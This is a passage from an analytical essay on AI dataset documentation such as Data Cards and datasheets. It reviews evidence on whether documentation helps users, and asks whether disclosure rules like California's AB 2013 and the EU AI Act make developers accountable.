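The format's designers advised on the MIAP card, and a human-centred designer worked on the translation card, so a meeting with the same experts and no template might have raised the same questions. The translation case is still fairly convincing evidence that having to explain a dataset can expose decisions its makers never properly made. In both cases the reported benefits came mainly from writing and reviewing a card. There is much less evidence on whether a finished card helps people who find it later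 decide if they should use the data.

Boyd (2021) comes closer to that situation in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. As the title indicates, Boyd concluded that giving engineers a datasheet made them better at spotting and understanding ethical issues. Datasheets are longer than most cards, so a card might work less well, or might work better if more people finish reading it. Engineers who notice a problem may still not drop the dataset or restrict its use. None of the studies described here compares decisions made with and without a Data Card.

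Other researchers have asked practitioners about documentation instead of testing its effects. Heger and colleagues (2022) studied what machine-learning practitioners need from data documentation and what they find difficult about it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who considered documentation one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into production. According to that study, the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Practitioners clearly want better documentation, but they won't necessarily act on that.

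Kaggle users say they pay attention to dataset descriptions. For *Kaggle Data Community Survey*, Koesten, Yew and Gregory surveyed 434 members in 2021. Of the 293 who answered a question about choosing datasets, 92.3% rated a description of the data as important, and 87.1% rated explanations of columns or variables as important. When asked how they judged quality, 94% said it was important that the data were understandable. The publisher ranked last among the quality criteria, even though it is one of the 31 themes in Google's template.

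These answers come from only about 1% of the people invited, and 83% of respondents said they used Kaggle datasets to learn new skills. Someone practising on a dataset has less reason to care where it came from than a company building a product. Two-thirds also said they at least sometimes downloaded a dataset before deciding whether to work with it, which means many check the files as well as the description.

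In Yang and colleagues' data, the 30.9% of datasets with non-empty cards received 95.0% of all downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but owners and users also have more reason to complete a card when the dataset is popular. The researchers tried to isolate one effect by training a language model to predict downloads from a card's text. When they deleted the section on how to use the dataset, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. They didn't change any real cards, so this result reflects what the model had learned about popular cards and doesn't show how users would respond.

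Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that, in two varied samples, model cards that shared more words with the zero draft tended to belong to models with more downloads, but the link was weak, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. They found no such link among the most popular models. Their word counts may be unreliable, because they implausibly list "available", "number" and "base" among the words that appear in none of about 1.6 million model cards.

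Winata and colleagues found that, in a sample of NeurIPS submissions, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to include guidelines for collecting the data. They take this as a sign that the conference's standards had influenced even the rejected papers. The similar rates also suggest that including such guidelines had little effect on acceptance.

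## Whether documentation makes AI developers accountable

Even when a card is well written and carefully read, its authors may not have to answer to anyone. Most of the debate about whether documentation can fix this concerns AI documentation in general, not Data Cards specifically. Google's designers, supporters of common standards and critics of disclosure agree on a good deal, but they disagree about who should be able to read the answers in the documentation, who checks them, and what happens when an answer is missing or false.

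Pushkarna and colleagues argue that if only specialists can follow a dataset's documentation, the people in an organisation who understand the dataset best "become de-facto decision makers", and colleagues with other expertise take less part, especially when a task is urgent. A card that a newcomer can follow gives those colleagues enough information to ask questions and object. The designers also want each field assigned to the person best placed to fill it in, and their checklist for the planning stage includes "accountable parties". They thought searchable collections of cards could go further, "measurably distributing the accountability of how datasets are used", but they don't explain how to measure this.

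Pushkarna and Zaldivar describe a Google data operations team that built its own template with early Playbook exercises. The team used it to take requests from researchers, collect information from the companies labelling the data, and manage approvals. If an approval depends on the card, a missing answer can delay the dataset, but Pushkarna and Zaldivar don't say whether that ever happened.

The designers never claimed that a card was enough. They said that the Playbook was not a comprehensive solution for accountability and that transparency documents "must be amenable to 3rd party evaluation". They also wanted disclosure that didn't leave creators "vulnerable beyond reason". That is a fair thing for a company to want, but holding creators accountable means they can face consequences, which makes them vulnerable to some degree.

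### The case for common standards

Supporters of standards think a disclosure is of little use if outsiders can't compare it with others. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy organisation, make much of this case in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, which reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, with some overlap. Common formats help people search for datasets and compare them, and show writers how much detail to give. An answer chosen from fixed categories can also trigger an action, such as scheduling a review. But a rigid form may trigger the wrong remedy, or miss a risk that its designers didn't foresee. Winecoff and Bogen therefore favour mixing standard and adaptable parts, which is close to what Google's designers attempted.

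*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to companies that make large general-purpose models, scoring 13 of them on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, including the largest sources of licensed data, the instructions given to people who produce data, and the mix of languages. The researchers hope their indicators will support "industry standards and norms, including via mandated disclosure requirements". On many of the topics where companies disclose little, the researchers don't expect market forces to bring improvement.

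Two governments now require some disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law lists 12 categories of information and covers systems released since January 2022. The categories include whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material and how the developer cleaned the data. *AB 2013* (2024), a note from the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the bill's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services".

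The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. The template includes a field for developers who scraped the web to list the domains that supplied the most content.

Neither law counts as an adoption of Data Cards. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) credits earlier research on documentation with motivating such rules, and mentions Dataset Nutrition Labels, a separate 2018 format. Wan and colleagues say policymakers drew on the first edition of their own index for the AI Act's transparency requirements.

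### The critics

Critics argue that information changes little unless someone has the power to act on it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued this about algorithms in general, saying that people may be able to see inside a system and still be unable to change it.

Some template designers share this worry. McMillan-Major and colleagues, who built the Hugging Face and GEM templates, warned that documenting a dataset's limitations may let its creators "abdicate responsibility for these limitations". They also feared that authors would justify work that causes known harms by documenting those harms. For example, a team that finds its age labels are unreliable for older people could mention the problem in the card instead of correcting the labels, then later say that it had warned users. The researchers give no example of this happening, and they still published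 their templates. They saw it as a risk for organisations to manage, along with the burden that documentation puts on researchers with little money or experience.

Winecoff and Bogen supply the most evidence for the sceptical side, although they favour documentation. They call the empirical evidence directly linking documentation to better governance "limited". Much of the literature consists of plausible theories about how documentation might help, for instance by informing later users or prompting a team to think about ethics. Their review includes the Data Cards paper. One of their examples of documentation working, a team thinking through how to label gender, matches the translation case at Google.

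The studies they reviewed also show why the theories can fail. Practitioners often believe that documentation counts for less in their evaluations and promotions than building products does. The people who write it often do not benefit from it. Someone who identifies a problem may lack the authority to fix it. In an ethnographic study, practitioners who labelled data recognised that identity is complex, but their organisation still sorted race into a few mutually exclusive categories. The researchers concluded that business demands largely determined what the organisation documented and how.

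Another study, which appears to be Boyd's experiment with datasheets, looked separately at whether practitioners noticed ethical problems and whether they acted on them. Practitioners without documentation raised fewer ethical concerns on their own than those with it, but often recognised them once a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to come up with a concrete plan. This was a single laboratory study, but it suggests that documentation can draw people's attention to a problem without giving them a way to respond.

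These findings could support compulsory disclosure, since Winecoff and Bogen also report that organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client asks for it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that the current kind of mandate would help even if companies had to give more detail. Orr objects that the laws require companies to disclose what a dataset contains but reveal very little about why its makers chose those contents. Documentation written afterwards also makes a messy, improvised process look orderly, which hides the fact that people could have decided differently.

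Orr's criticism applies more to the two laws than to Google's template, because the template includes microscope questions about the reasons Orr finds missing. It does apply to a card written after the dataset is finished. Writing the card while building the dataset, as Google's designers advise, would partly address the criticism, provided the team records the options it rejected.

### Who can read the answers

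Pushkarna and colleagues at Google designed Data Cards for agents who have technical expertise or can call on someone who does. In an earlier draft of their paper, they counted investigative journalists and community representatives as agents, so their intended readers included outsiders who might challenge a company. But they grouped non-profit organisations and legal representatives with the users of products, who weren't the intended readers. They allowed that one person could belong to several groups. Still, a lawyer acting for someone harmed by a biased system needs the dataset's history at least as much as an engineer choosing training data does.

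Public documentation also has to be understandable to non-experts. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which non-technical practitioners used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion couldn't identify the model's basic purpose. Interactive documents and versions tailored to particular readers may help, but they take more work to maintain.

The first disclosures under AB 2013 are easy to read because they contain so little. According to Orr, OpenAI disclosed that its training data come from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Copyright holders can't tell from this whether OpenAI used their work. Orr also finds that readers can't use the disclosures to compare how different companies' datasets might affect particular groups of people. Consumers can't yet do much of the comparing that Irwin had in mind.

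Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* also criticizes Anthropic's disclosure, saying it obviously failed to meet the spirit of the law. This is one commentator's opinion, but the commentator is broadly sympathetic to the industry on copyright and dislikes parts of AB 2013.

### Who checks them

The Playbook leaves an organisation to check its own cards. If the dataset is public, outsiders can compare the card's figures with the data files.

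Outsiders generally can't do this with the training data of leading commercial models, and models anyone can download are often little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model along with the data and training code.

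Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average score across all topics was about 41 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, where Data Cards began, was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The index covers only what companies disclose, so Google may keep much better records internally.

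The drop from 2024 partly reflects changes to the test. The researchers replaced many of the indicators, assessed some companies for the first time and gathered information on several that hadn't submitted reports. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

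An outside index is better at checking whether companies answer than whether their answers are true. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports and the index team prepared the other six. Wan and colleagues could compare a company's statements with other public information, but that does not replace inspecting the training data. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure effort.

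The index came out before AB 2013 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has worked. Newer models have since replaced the ones it assessed, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Orr's discouraging account of the first disclosures is better evidence of the law's effect.

### What follows from a missing or false answer

Pushkarna and colleagues describe no penalty for a producer who ignores a reviewer's poor grade or who writes "N/A" instead of finding out the answer.

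AB 2013 creates a legal duty but provides little means of enforcing it. Crowell points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law has no compliance mechanism and doesn't define "high-level". Because the law doesn't say how detailed the required summary must be, it would be hard to prove that a vague one breaks it. In *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, a third law firm, FKKS, does see potential for private lawsuits.

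xAI sued over AB 2013, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compelled it to speak, in violation of the First. Orr reports that a federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. xAI would have had little reason to sue if the law could never make it disclose anything of value.

Honest documentation can also expose developers to expensive lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and Orr argues that such litigation has encouraged developers to stay opaque. A detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs, and developers risk little by keeping the list vague under a law that has no enforcer. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that practitioners may similarly fear recording ethical harms in case outsiders obtain the documents.

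The reputational penalty seems weak. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

The EU's rule is a better test of whether sanctions make disclosure work, because it provides for official checks of the training-data summary and for penalties, and AB 2013 provides for neither. The Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

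Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the results. Earlier evidence is mixed. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models scored slightly higher on the 2025 index, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. If European summaries become specific enough for outsiders to catch errors, that would suggest California's main problem is weak enforcement. If they stay vague despite the threat of fines, Orr's complaint that the laws require the wrong disclosures will look stronger.
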